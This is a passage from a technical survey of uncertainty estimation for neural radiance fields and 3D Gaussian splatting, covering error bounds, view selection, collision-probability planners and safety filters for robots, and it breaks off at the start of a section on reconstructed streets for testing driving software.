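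The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty looks sensible in the paper's examples. Aleatoric uncertainty dominated on a reflective display case, and epistemic uncertainty dominated when a model trained on five images from the front rendered other sides. As the number of cluttered photographs of one scene increased from 10 to 50, aleatoric uncertainty generally rose and epistemic uncertainty fell.

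Earlier papers had used different networks and data splits, so Duan and Wong compared six methods on the same NeRF, Nerfacto. They trained it on LLFF, a set of eight real scenes, with only three images per scene, and on cluttered photographs from the RobustNeRF data. They used AUSE to measure how well each method ranked colour errors, using root-mean-square error.

| Method | LLFF, NLL | LLFF, AUSE | RobustNeRF data, NLL | RobustNeRF data, AUSE |
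|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (random units switched off) | 90.68 | 0.0742 | 22.88 | 0.0284 |
| Learned variance, normal distribution | 55.36 | 0.0674 | 10.49 | 0.0250 |
| Learned mixture of Laplace distributions | 2.25 | 0.0814 | −1.39 | 0.0304 |
| Ensemble of five | 11.17 | 0.0513 | 4.63 | 0.0164 |
| Ensemble with density term | 9.73 | 0.0521 | 4.11 | 0.0283 |
| Evidential NeRF | 0.68 | 0.0578 | −1.27 | 0.0221 |

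On LLFF, the ensemble ranks errors best, with an AUSE of 0.0513 against 0.0578 for Evidential NeRF, but Evidential NeRF has a much better NLL, 0.68 against 11.17. The difference between ranking and likelihood is clearest for the Laplace mixture, which ranks errors worst on both datasets but has one of the two best likelihoods. Part of the NLL advantage of Evidential NeRF and the Laplace mixture may come from the shape of their distributions, which allow for occasional large errors that a normal distribution makes almost impossible.

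Sünderhauf and colleagues' density term improved the ensemble's NLL only slightly and made its ranking on the RobustNeRF data much worse. They obtained their large gain with a different NeRF and more training images, so it does not carry over to every setting.

Evidential NeRF trained in 14 minutes, compared with 59 for the ensemble, and rendered almost five times as fast. Its main limitation is that it treats density as certain, so it can estimate uncertainty about a wall's colour but not about its position.

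### Consistency between nearby views

A correct surface should look the same distance away from two neighbouring cameras, once one allows for their positions. A floater or a smear often does not. Chen, Burgdorfer and Mordohai (2026), in *VCURF*, turn this into a test that works on any NeRF or 3DGS model:

1. Render colour and depth from the view of interest.
2. Place six virtual cameras around it at random, within a distance of 10% of the median depth. For a room with a median depth of 5 metres, that is half a metre.
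3. Render colour and depth from each virtual camera.
4. Use the depth of each original pixel to find the same 3D point in the virtual views, and add up the differences in colour and depth.

A pixel with fewer than two valid matches gets the maximum uncertainty. The method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters. WarpRF, by Safadoust and colleagues, makes a similar comparison with the training views, which are at varying distances from the new view.

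Chen and colleagues trained 3DGS models on 20 photographs per scene. To score the methods, they tracked the average colour error as they added pixels from least to most uncertain, then measured the area under that curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Mip-NeRF 360 | Tanks and Temples, Deep Blending | Synthetic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FisherRF | 1.32 | 3.26 | 0.90 |
| WarpRF | 0.76 | 1.99 | not reported |
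| VCURF | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.70 |
| Ensemble of five (colour variance) | 0.69 | 1.66 | 0.23 |
| Perfect ranking of one model's errors | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

VCURF was the best of the single-model methods and about level with the ensemble on Mip-NeRF 360. The ensemble's scores are not fully comparable, because averaging five renderings also reduces the errors. All the methods were far from a perfect ranking.

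A consistency test cannot reveal an error that looks solid. If a NeRF puts the white wall at two metres instead of four, every virtual camera shows a solid wall at two metres, so the views match. The test also misses the reversed room behind a mirror and the flickering screen, which the model stores as one steady average. In the unseen corner, it detects a jumble of stray density but not a smooth invented wall. VCURF also rescales its differences within each image, so its output ranks pixels but does not measure the size of an error.

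### Noise, unseen sides, clutter and poses

The 2024 comparison by Klasson and colleagues predates VCURF and Evidential NeRF but covers more causes of error than most later work. They added uncertainty estimates to Nerfacto and to Splatfacto, a version of 3DGS. "Laplace" in the table is an approximation like that of Goli and colleagues, applied to the last layers of the network. In the unseen-side test, the training cameras were on one side of the scene and the test cameras on the other. The clutter test used the RobustNeRF data. Lower values are better throughout the table.

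| Method | Unseen side: NLL | AUSE | AUCE | Clutter: NLL | AUSE | AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance, NeRF | 7.23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Learned variance, 3DGS | 14.30 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 3.48 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, NeRF | 11.14 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 2.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Laplace, NeRF | 13.61 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble, NeRF | 3.54 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.35 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
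| Ensemble, 3DGS | 9.02 | 0.48 | 0.22 | −1.03 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

On the unseen side, the 3DGS ensemble was the best calibrated but the worst at ranking errors. It assigned high uncertainty mostly to badly reconstructed parts, not to the parts no camera had seen. The NeRF ensemble assigned high uncertainty to both and had the best negative log-likelihood (NLL) and area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE).

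With cluttered photographs, the 3DGS ensemble produced by far the best images (26.7 dB, against 23.5 dB for the NeRF ensemble), which probably accounts for much of its NLL. In scenes with heavy occlusion, the ensembles ranked errors about as well as in easier scenes, while the other methods got worse.

When Klasson and colleagues added noise to the training photographs, the average variance rose for most methods, as it should. When they blurred the photographs instead, errors grew but the ensembles' average variances fell slightly, and both AUSE and AUCE got worse for every method. Blur that looks the same in all the photographs makes them wrong in the same way, so the photographs remain consistent with one another and the models trained on them make similar predictions.

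Adding training views improved the calibration of learned variances, which were too small when there were few views. Ensembles became more overconfident as views were added, although their ranking of errors improved.

For camera poses, Klasson and colleagues measured how strongly a NeRF's rendered colours change when the camera moves, instead of comparing the estimators. The colours changed most at edges and fine details. This shows where a pose error would matter, but it doesn't show whether a pose is wrong.

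### From a predicted error to a bound

Predicting errors directly requires examples of errors, which Gottwald and colleagues get from the training photographs, where the true colours are known. They attach to each ellipsoid of a 3DGS model 13 numbers that record how visible it was and how large the errors were where it appeared. They then render these numbers like colours, and a regression trained on one held-out photograph converts the rendered numbers into a predicted error for each pixel. This works for any kind of error included in the regression's training data, but the prediction comes without a guarantee.

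QuantileGS, by Xu and colleagues, predicts the error at each pixel rendered from a finished 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) model, without changing the model. A pixel's error is the absolute difference between its rendered and true colour values, averaged over red, green and blue. The method gives each ellipsoid in the model two extra numbers, which the program renders into a predicted median error and a predicted 90th percentile, q̂, for each pixel. To learn the 90th percentile, training penalises each unit of underestimation nine times as much as a unit of overestimation, so the prediction settles at a value that about one error in ten exceeds.

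These predictions fit the photographs used to build the model and tend to be too optimistic elsewhere. The correction method is conformal calibration, which uses photographs held back from all earlier steps. For each pixel in them, the program calculates a score

$$s = \frac{e - \hat{q}}{D}$$

where e is the true error and D is the gap between the predicted median and the predicted 90th percentile. With n calibration pixels and a target of 90%, it sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉, called ĉ. The bound for a new pixel is q̂ + ĉD.

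With nine calibration pixels, the position is ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so ĉ is the largest score. Suppose that score belongs to a pixel with an error of 0.16, a predicted 90th percentile of 0.10 and a gap of 0.04. Then ĉ = (0.16 − 0.10)/0.04 = 1.5. A new pixel with a predicted 90th percentile of 0.05 and a gap of 0.02 gets a bound of 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.08.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning the nine calibration scores and the new one are equally likely to come in any order. The new score then has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so it exceeds ĉ at most 10% of the time. The bounds still hold if the predicted percentiles are inaccurate, but they become wide if the percentiles are poor.

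| Dataset | Coverage before calibration | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 69.6% | 89.6% |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 80.1% | 92.1% |
| Light Field | 96.3% | 96.4% |

Calibration barely changed the ranking. On LLFF, AUSE went from 0.250 to 0.249 while coverage rose by 20 percentage points, so a test that scored only the ranking would have missed the improvement. However, photographs used for calibration cannot also be used to build the model. On Mip-NeRF 360, QuantileGS had a PSNR of 27.2 dB, against 27.4 to 27.7 dB for the four other 3DGS methods compared.

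Exchangeability is easy to violate. If the calibration photographs come from the same path as the training photographs and a robot then looks behind the pillar, errors there are likely to be larger than any in the calibration set, and the 90% figure no longer applies. Desiatov and Sattler saw such a drop in quality away from the training path. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the calibration and test photographs separate does not by itself establish exchangeability.

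### Coverage on average and coverage in each view

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all pixels. A method that misses 10% of the pixels in every view has the same coverage as one that misses 20% in half the views and none in the rest. The misses can also all fall in one place. If the corner behind the pillar fills 5% of the test pixels, the bound can fail on every one of them while coverage is still 95%.

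Chu and colleagues measured this effect on 13 scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS). Calibration on pooled pixels covered 89.9% of all pixels, close to the 90% target, but only 61.4% of views had at least 90% of their pixels covered.

To fix this, Chu and colleagues calibrate on whole views. For each held-out view, the program finds the smallest multiplier that makes the error bounds cover 90% of its pixels. It then sorts the multipliers and picks one the way QuantileGS picks a score. With a target of 90% of views, this takes at least nine calibration views, and a single unusually hard one can widen the bounds everywhere. In about 92% of new views, the bounds then covered at least 90% of the pixels. To keep the bounds narrow, Chu and colleagues also predict how difficult each view will be, from features such as its distance from the training cameras. This made the bounds 22% narrower on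 average than a single width for all pixels. The new guarantee still holds only on average over views like the calibration views, not separately for each camera position.

Both methods bound errors in colour, because calibration compares renderings with photographs, which contain no depth. If a white wall four metres away is reconstructed at two metres, the colour error is zero, so a tight colour bound is correct even though the wall is two metres out of place. The same procedure could bound depth errors if the calibration set included measured depths, for example from a laser scanner. Without measured depths, a robot cannot use the colour bound as a safety margin in metres.

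### Choosing the next photograph

Uncertainty estimates can also guide a camera to its next position, a task called active view selection. The usual rule is to take the next photograph where the model is most uncertain, which often works better than choosing at random. Duan and Wong started an Evidential NeRF with five photographs of one scene and added five at a time. Choosing those with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave a noticeably higher PSNR than random choice, averaged over three runs. *A Test-Time Solver for Uncertainty-Aware 4D Novel View Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar result on one indoor scene and explains that the most uncertain candidate usually showed a part of the scene that no photograph covered yet.

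Xu and colleagues compared complete methods for selecting photographs on nine scenes, with 20 photographs per scene for reconstruction. The 3DGS models averaged 19.4 dB with random selection, 20.3 dB with FisherRF and 21.1 dB with QuantileGS. However, QuantileGS also used reserved photographs, which the other methods did not have, to fit and calibrate its error bounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule's assumption that the view with the largest error is the most useful one to add. They compared VCURF with an "oracle" that always chose the candidate view with the largest true colour error. If the assumption were right, the oracle should have outperformed VCURF.

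| Average over four scenes | Highest true error | Highest VCURF uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB), higher is better | 20.18 | 20.38 |
| SSIM, higher is better | 0.553 | 0.589 |
| LPIPS, lower is better | 0.386 | 0.355 |

VCURF did better on all three averages, even though it only estimates the errors that the oracle was given. Its margin in PSNR was small, and the oracle had the higher PSNR on two of the four scenes, but VCURF had the better LPIPS on all four. Chen and colleagues explain that a view with a large error may overlap heavily with photographs the model already has. The flickering screen is an extreme case. Its error is always large, so the oracle could keep choosing views of it even after a hundred photographs, when one more would add almost no information.

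Another approach is to choose views by coverage, meaning how much poorly observed surface they show. *Coverage Optimization for Camera View Selection* (2026) derives such a rule by simplifying the Fisher information criterion, which it criticizes as computationally demanding, sensitive to noise and dependent on quantities that change quickly during training. Chen and colleagues also cite a test in which a coverage rule from a later version of Gottwald and colleagues' work outperformed methods based on uncertainty. But a coverage rule can overlook deeply recessed or finely detailed places that need extra photographs, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining it with a local estimate of error.

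## Treating density as solid matter in robot planning

To plan a path, a robot needs to know where its body can go without hitting anything. This depends on occupancy, which a radiance field does not store, so planners have to infer it from volume density or from the depth at which a particular camera's rays stop.

A density value alone does not show that something is solid. A density of 5 per metre stops about 5% of rays over one centimetre and more than 99% over a metre, so it could describe a faint film or a thick bank of fog. The value also depends on the unit of length, and programs often rescale a scene to fit a standard box before training. A density of 100 per unit is only 10 per metre if one unit is ten metres.

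### Depth in empty space

Suppose a camera looks past the edge of a post 2 metres away at a wall 10 metres away, and the model gives each of them half the weight along one ray. The expected depth is

$$D = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6 \text{ metres}$$

Nothing stands at 6 metres, and a planner that treats the first 6 metres as clear may drive the robot into the post at 2 metres. The median depth is unstable here because it changes from 2 metres to 10 metres when the post's share of the weight falls from 51% to 49%.

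Dex-NeRF, a system for grasping transparent objects, takes depth to be the distance to the first point along the ray where the density exceeds a fixed threshold, however little light stops there. The pane of glass from an earlier section stops 8% of the light at 2 metres, in front of a wall at 5 metres. If the pane is 5 millimetres thick, its density is about 17 per metre. With a threshold of 10 per metre, Dex-NeRF would detect the glass at 2 metres, while the expected depth is 4.76 metres. It would also mistake a floater of the same density for an object, so the method needs a clean reconstruction. *CATNIPS*, by Chen, Culbertson and Schwager, reports that Dex-NeRF produced better grasps than a depth camera did.

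A robot moving through a room needs information about all the space around it, not only what one camera sees, so planners for moving robots often use density directly. NeRF-Nav, a 2022 planner by a group that included all three CATNIPS researchers, checks the density at points on the robot's body and penalizes paths that pass through dense regions. Other penalties can outweigh this one. If brushing a wall adds 3 to a path's total penalty and the detour around it adds 4, the path with the lowest total touches the wall. NeRF-Nav also does not calculate how likely a collision is.

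### From rendering to a collision probability

CATNIPS replaces the penalty with a probability. It treats a NeRF as a Poisson point process, a random scatter of particles in space. An intensity λ sets how densely the particles fall at each location, and its integral over a region is the expected number of particles there, Λ. The counts in separate regions are independent. The chance that a region B contains no particles at all, its void probability, is

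$$P(\text{empty}) = \exp\left(-\int_B \lambda(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}\right) = e^{-\Lambda}$$

If the expected number of particles inside the robot's body is 0.05, the probability that it contains none is e^(−0.05) = 95.1%. If the expected number is 3, the probability is 5%.

The argument has four steps:

1. The rendered colour of a pixel equals the expected colour of the first particle that its ray meets. To show this, Chen and colleagues cut the narrow pyramid of space behind a pixel into thin slices. A ray passes a slice if the slice is empty. The slices are independent, so their void probabilities multiply, and the product is NeRF's formula for transmittance.
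2. The density of a trained NeRF therefore acts as the intensity of a Poisson process, up to a constant factor. This step assumes that density and colour barely vary within the width of a pixel, and that no two training rays cross.
3. Adding up the density over the robot's body then gives the expected number of particles inside it, and from that a probability of collision.
4. A path on which this probability stays low enough is safe to a level that the user chooses.

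The third step needs a particle size, because density counts stops per unit of length while the number of particles in a body depends on its volume. Training does not determine this size, so Chen and colleagues base it on the width of a pixel and the spacing of samples along a ray. They also tolerate a small overlap between the robot and its surroundings. If the tolerated volume holds n particles, the robot is safe with probability

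$$P(N \le n) = e^{-\Lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{\Lambda^i}{i!}$$

To plan a path, the program divides the scene into a grid of 150 cells on each side and adds up the density in each cell. It then places a sphere that encloses the robot at every cell and sums the density the sphere could touch. If the resulting probability of avoiding a collision is below the chosen level, such as 95%, the program marks the cell as unsafe. It then finds a chain of safe cells from start to goal, widens the chain into a tube of boxes, and fits smooth curves that cannot leave the boxes. Planning takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for NeRF-Nav.

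### Testing the steps

The first step is mathematically correct and shows that a NeRF can be interpreted as a Poisson process. But it holds for any density field, including a wrong one, so it does not show that the process gives the right probability of finding an obstacle in the real room.

The second step relies on training to supply those odds, but training only matches average colours. As the haze, board and wall example showed, a single solid surface can produce the same pixel as several half-transparent layers, so a matching colour does not show how likely an obstacle is at any of those distances. Chen and colleagues describe training as matching the mean, or first moment, of the colour distribution, and suggest that their interpretation could lead to other loss functions.

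Treating separate regions as independent causes a further problem. Suppose the planner tolerates 50 particles inside the robot. It then meets a 95% safety requirement if the expected number is about 40, and a 99% requirement if it is about 36. Cutting the stated risk from one in twenty to one in a hundred takes only a tenth less density, because the random variations of many independent particles largely cancel out. Errors in a reconstruction are not independent. If the model places a white wall at two metres when it is actually at four, all the wall's particles are misplaced together.

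The third step turns missing density into a confident prediction of free space. If the model leaves out a glass door, a thin cable or anything else that the photographs did not capture well enough to reconstruct, Λ is zero there, so the void probability is 100%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the collision probability reflects the quality of the NeRF near the robot, so the same position may have a higher probability in a poor model than in a good one. This is true when poor data spreads density into empty space. If training smears a wall into a metre of haze, a robot half a metre in front of the wall overlaps the haze, and its collision probability rises. But poor data can also remove density. In the ensemble experiment by Sünderhauf and colleagues described earlier, all the models left an unphotographed stretch of floor almost without density. CATNIPS would rate that space as safe, and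 would do the same for the space in front of the real white wall if the model had a sharp, solid wall somewhere else.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the fourth step's guarantee applies to each point on a path, not to the path as a whole. If a path passes ten places with independent risks of 5% each, the chance of passing all ten safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the ten risks all depend on the same error in the map, the chance could be as high as 95%, even though the guarantee for each point is the same.

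### Three scenes and twelve flights

Chen and colleagues tested CATNIPS on NeRFs of three scenes. Stonehenge is synthetic, while Statues and Flightroom are real places they photographed with a phone. In each scene, they planned paths for a simulated drone between 100 pairs of start and goal points around a circle. They compared CATNIPS with NeRF-Nav and with a planner that treats a grid cell as solid when its density exceeds a threshold.

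NeRF-Nav produced paths that collided with the scene at all three penalty weights tested. It also took the longest detours. Raising the weight made the paths safer on average, but the highest weight tended to cause numerical problems.

CATNIPS chose density thresholds that made the threshold planner perform about as well as its own planner in Stonehenge, then used the same thresholds in the other scenes. A threshold of 10,000 was reasonably safe in Stonehenge but unsafe in both real scenes. Part of the reason may be that the unit of length differs between scenes, because the program rescales each one so that its cameras fit in a box of the same size.

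With CATNIPS, the share of path points that stayed within the tolerated overlap exceeded the chosen probability in every setting and was usually close to 100%, so the probabilities were conservative. The share of whole paths without a violation also tended to meet the chosen level, although the theory does not guarantee this. A path counted as safe could still involve some contact, because the tolerated overlap in Stonehenge ranged from 0.3% to 13% of the robot's volume.

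They judged collisions against what they call a ground-truth mesh. For Stonehenge, this mesh is independent of the NeRF, because the scene began as a computer model whose true shape is known. For the two real scenes, they do not explain where the mesh came from. If they extracted it from the NeRF, an obstacle missing from the NeRF would also be missing from the test.

They also flew a real drone through Flightroom twelve times without a collision. This is an independent test, because the drone would have hit a real obstacle whether or not the map contained it. But twelve flights are too few to establish that the risk is low. Even if the true collision rate were 22% per flight, all twelve flights would avoid a collision about one time in twenty.

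### Ellipsoids as obstacles

3DGS has no density to integrate at a point, but its list of ellipsoids offers a simpler test for collisions. Timothy Chen, the first author of CATNIPS, also led work on this approach. Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024), in *Splat-Nav*, treat each ellipsoid as a solid object. A point **x** is inside an obstacle if

$$(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) \le c^2$$

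where **μ** is the ellipsoid's centre, Σ describes its shape and c sets how far out it counts as solid. A Gaussian has no edge, so somebody has to choose c. The original 3DGS renderer uses a cut-off that contains 99% of the Gaussian, which corresponds to c = 3.4. For an ellipsoid with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the obstacle then extends 34 centimetres from the centre. Splat-Nav uses c = 1, which gives 10 centimetres, because the outer parts are almost transparent and the smaller shapes match the rendered depth closely. Chen and colleagues leave a proper calibration of the cut-off to future work.

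The planner also represents the robot as an ellipsoid and checks whether this ellipsoid intersects any in the map. It then builds a flat-sided corridor of free space and fits a smooth curve inside it, at least twice a second. A companion program estimates the drone's position from its camera images about 25 times a second.

Splat-Nav's planned paths were always safe in simulation, while four versions of a planner based on point clouds sometimes collided or found no path. This comparison judged safety against the full set of ellipsoids, which was the robot's own map. More than 120 flights with a real drone provide independent evidence. In these flights, Splat-Nav was about as safe and fast as the same planner using positions from motion-capture cameras or another tracking method. This shows that its position estimates were good enough, but all the flights relied on the same kind of map.

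Splat-Nav also provides some independent evidence about the shape of its map. In the Stonehenge scene, the average distance between a mesh from the 3DGS model and the true surface was 0.031, compared with 0.081 for a point cloud from a NeRF. The researchers had not removed outliers from the NeRF cloud, which probably exaggerates the gap.

The main limitation, as Chen and colleagues put it, is that "we cannot avoid what we cannot see." A map of ellipsoids makes this worse because it cannot mark a place as unknown, whereas a conventional grid map can label each cell as occupied, free or unobserved. In *Gaussian Splatting as a Unified Representation for Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, Ong, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that a 3DGS map does not explicitly record free or hidden space, yet their own planner uses the ellipsoids to decide whether a point is free. If no camera captured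 the space behind a pillar, the map has no ellipsoids there, so the planner finds no obstacle.

Their robot covered up to 1.26 kilometres in one outdoor trial, using a laser scanner and a stereo camera. They report that 3DGS can represent thin obstacles such as lampposts accurately, but that drift in the robot's estimated position and misalignment between the sensors caused map errors.

### Control barrier functions

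A planner chooses a whole path in advance. A safety filter works at a lower level by checking each command just before the robot carries it out, whether the command comes from a planner or from a human pilot. Chen, Swann and colleagues (2024), in *SAFER-Splat*, built such a filter for 3DGS maps with a control barrier function, a formula that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a spherical robot of radius r outside an ellipsoid, it is

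$$h = d^2 - (r+b)^2$$

Here d is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point of the ellipsoid, and b is an extra buffer. The filter limits how fast h may fall. In the simplest version, the limit is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

with a positive constant α. Suppose the robot has a radius of 20 centimetres and a buffer of 10, and α is 1 per second. At a distance of 50 centimetres, h = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the robot may approach the obstacle at up to 16 centimetres per second. At 31 centimetres, the limit is about 1 centimetre per second. At 30 centimetres, h is zero and the robot may not get any closer. SAFER-Splat controls acceleration instead of speed, so it uses a version of the rule with second derivatives.

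Each ellipsoid near the robot adds one such condition. The filter finds the command that satisfies all the conditions and is closest to the requested one, so it leaves safe commands unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable command always exists if the robot starts in a safe position and its acceleration can be set directly. The filter ran 15 times a second while the robot was still building its map. In tests with a real drone, a human pilot tried but failed to force a collision.

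The proof concerns the ellipsoids in the map. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a small gap between the ellipsoids and the real surfaces, which the buffer b is meant to cover. They say users should choose the buffer based on their knowledge of the application, but this is difficult without measurements of the map's errors. The gap can be large. In Desiatov and Sattler's indoor tests, many surface points were more than 5 centimetres from the laser scan. If an obstacle is missing from the map altogether, no buffer of reasonable size can cover it.

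A distance rule also ignores where the robot is heading until it gets close. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2025), in *Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions*, use the direction of travel instead. Let **r** point from the robot to the centre of an ellipsoid, let **v** be the robot's velocity and let A = Σ⁻¹. A robot that keeps going straight towards the obstacle will hit it if

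$$(\mathbf{v}^TA\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{r}^TA\mathbf{r}-c^2) - (\mathbf{r}^TA\mathbf{v})^2 \le 0$$

For a sphere of radius 1 metre whose centre is 5 metres ahead, the velocity (1, 0, 0) gives 1 × 24 − 25 = −1, so the robot will collide with the sphere. The velocity (1, 0.3, 0) gives 1.09 × 24 − 25 = 1.16, so the robot will miss it. The filter can therefore start a gentle turn while the robot is still far away.

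In 50 simulated runs through a 3DGS model of Stonehenge, this filter took a third of SAFER-Splat's planning time, with almost the same success rate and smoother motion. Tscholl and colleagues note that some of its paths were shorter because they ended early when no permitted command existed, so the comparison of smoothness is not entirely fair. This happened when the robot started very close to an obstacle, where SAFER-Splat did better. They treated the robot as a point and mention no standard for judging safety other than the ellipsoids.

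### What the size of an ellipsoid means

Several methods from 2026 treat an obstacle's position as uncertain and base the amount of uncertainty on the size of its ellipsoid. *Splat-CBF* (Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee, 2026) models the distance to an obstacle as a normal distribution. The mean is the distance to the ellipsoid's centre, and the standard deviation is the ellipsoid's largest width. The filter uses the average value-at-risk, which is the average of the shortest distances in this distribution, for example the shortest 10%.

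If the centre is 1 metre away and the width is 20 centimetres, the average of the shortest 10% is

$$1 - 1.755 \times 0.2 = 0.65 \text{ metres}$$

For the shortest 30%, it is 0.77 metres, so a smaller percentage makes the robot more cautious. The filter subtracts the robot's radius and combines the results for all the ellipsoids into one smooth approximation of the smallest clearance, so it checks one condition instead of thousands.

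Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *SemSafe-3DGS*, add object-type labels to this filter and multiply the clearance by a factor that is smaller for more hazardous types. With a factor of 0.5, a clearance of 40 centimetres counts as 20, so the robot reacts earlier. A clearance of zero stays zero under any factor, so the label changes how the robot approaches an object much more than how close it may finally get.

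*CollisionSplatting*, by Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2026), measures distance relative to the robot's own shape. For a spherical robot of radius r and an obstacle at distance d from its centre, the measure is s² = (d/r)², which equals 1 at the robot's surface. The method estimates how much s² could vary given the ellipsoid's size, and subtracts a chosen number of standard deviations, n:

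$$\tilde{s}^2 = \max(0,\; s^2 - n\,\sigma_s)$$

With a radius of 30 centimetres and an obstacle centre 60 centimetres away, s² is 4. An ellipsoid 5 centimetres wide gives σₛ = 0.67, so with n = 2 the result is 2.67 and the method reports no collision. An ellipsoid 15 centimetres wide gives σₛ = 2, so the result is 0 and the method reports a collision.

Khorrambakht and colleagues describe the measure as probability-inspired and say that they have not calibrated it. It makes the robot more cautious around large ellipsoids, which they see as an advantage because poorly observed regions often have large ones. But size is not a reliable sign of poor observation. Training sets an ellipsoid's size to reproduce colours, so one large ellipsoid may represent a blank wall that many cameras captured clearly, and a floater may consist of small ones. The measure also adds no caution in regions with no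 ellipsoids. To remove floaters, their method discards ellipsoids that are both large and nearly transparent. This assumes that the obstacles of interest are not highly transparent, but a robot would need those ellipsoids to avoid a glass door.

The number of ellipsoids can mislead a planner as well. *FOCI* (Gomez Andreu, Martinez Cuenca et al., 2026) represents the robot as a few Gaussians and measures how much they overlap with the map's. This lets a four-legged robot turn sideways to fit through a narrow gap, which a planner that encloses the robot in a sphere would reject. But 3DGS places more ellipsoids where an image has more detail, so a page of printed text has a slightly higher collision cost than an equally solid blank wall. An object may also have no ellipsoids inside it, so a path that cuts through its surface can get stuck inside, with nothing to push it out. Like NeRF-Nav, FOCI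 treats collision as a cost, and Gomez Andreu and colleagues report that it occasionally accepts a colliding path in exchange for smoother motion.

### Safety rates measured on the robot's own map

In the Splat-CBF paper, Mollaei Khass and colleagues compare their filter with SAFER-Splat and PolyMerge. PolyMerge converts the ellipsoids into a smaller number of flat-sided solids before the robot starts. They ran 100 trials in each of four 3DGS scenes, with the same simulated robot and collision detector. A trial was safe if the robot never touched an obstacle, and successful if it covered at least about 90% of the distance to its goal. The table shows averages over the four scenes.

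| Filter | Safe trials | Successful trials | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMerge | 96.8% | 95.5% | 1.2 ms |
| SAFER-Splat | 99.5% | 88.5% | 63.8 ms |
| Splat-CBF, shortest 30% of distances | 99.5% | 93.3% | 1.0 ms |
| Splat-CBF, shortest 10% of distances | 99.5% | 83.5% | 1.0 ms |

The safety rate means little without the success rate, because a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. The more cautious setting of Splat-CBF kept the robot further from obstacles but did not raise the safety rate. In the Flight scene, it reduced the success rate from 85% to 64%. A successful trial could also be unsafe. In the Statues scene, PolyMerge succeeded in all 100 trials, but only 99 were safe.

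The SemSafe-3DGS paper reports similar rates in a separate simulation, also with four 3DGS scenes. SAFER-Splat was safe in 99.5% of trials. The new filter was safe in 99.3% at its less cautious setting and 98.8% at its more cautious one. The difference is small, but Mollaei Khass and colleagues suggest that extra caution can leave too little room to manoeuvre in cluttered scenes. The new filter took less than 3 milliseconds per step, compared with 81 for SAFER-Splat.

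Neither paper mentions checking these rates against an independent reference. Both build the barrier from the ellipsoids in the map, and the Splat-CBF paper defines safety with respect to the learned scene. The rates therefore measure how well each filter avoids obstacles in the map. If one route in twenty crossed an obstacle missing from the map, the measured rate could still be 99.5%, while a real robot might complete only 95% of the routes safely.

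Mollaei Khass and colleagues also drove a real wheeled robot through an indoor space without a collision. The absence of a collision is evidence independent of the map, but the smallest barrier value, 4.6 centimetres, comes from the map itself. Both papers report this same minimum and identical results from their shared simulation test, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

In that simulation, Splat-CBF also turns the camera to fill gaps in the map as the robot drives. It chooses views that should add the most information about the space near the planned path, but gives up a view if it conflicts with avoiding a collision. The robot reached its goal in 74 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for a version that only avoided collisions and had to slow down more often in poorly mapped areas. Splat-CBF uses FisherRF's measure of information, which assigns no value to places without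 ellipsoids. To compensate, it gives more priority to useful views when the robot gets close to unexplored space.

The evidence for CollisionSplatting is similar. Khorrambakht and colleagues tested how well each method predicted whether a small sphere would collide at points on a grid in the Stonehenge scene. Theirs was about as accurate as Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat but far faster. It made 1.6 million checks per second, against 162 and 218, partly because it checks many positions at once. They do not say whether the correct answers came from the true Stonehenge mesh or from the ellipsoids. When they raised n from 0 to 2, planned paths became 28% longer and the smallest distance to an obstacle grew by two thirds. They measured that distance to the centre of the nearest ellipsoid, so it depends on the map.

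They also had a robot arm move its camera to match five target images. Without a collision term, every planned motion hit the walls of a box. With the term, the arm kept an average clearance of 1.7 centimetres from the nearest ellipsoid, but its average position error rose from 1.5 to 3.1 centimetres. The real arm then reached a target without touching anything. This is independent evidence, though from a small demonstration.

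The robots' paths could easily have been checked independently of the 3DGS model in at least one scene. Splat-CBF, SemSafe-3DGS, CollisionSplatting and the collision-cone filter by Tscholl and colleagues were all tested in Stonehenge, a synthetic scene whose true mesh Chen and colleagues had already used to evaluate CATNIPS. That mesh contains every stone, including any missing from the 3DGS model.

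## Reconstructed streets as tests for self-driving software

Developers test driving software in streets reconstructed as radiance fields. The software receives images rendered from the 3D model as if they came from its own cameras, whereas a robot's planner uses the model directly. An error in the reconstruction matters when it changes how the software drives.

Recorded video alone makes a weak test because it does not change in response to the software's actions. If the software brakes behind a stopped lorry, the next recorded frame still shows the view from a car that kept moving. In such an open-loop test, engineers can only compare the planned path with the one the human driver took. In closed-loop simulation, the software's actions determine what its simulated sensors record next. This requires images from positions the recording car never occupied.

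### From a recorded drive to a simulator

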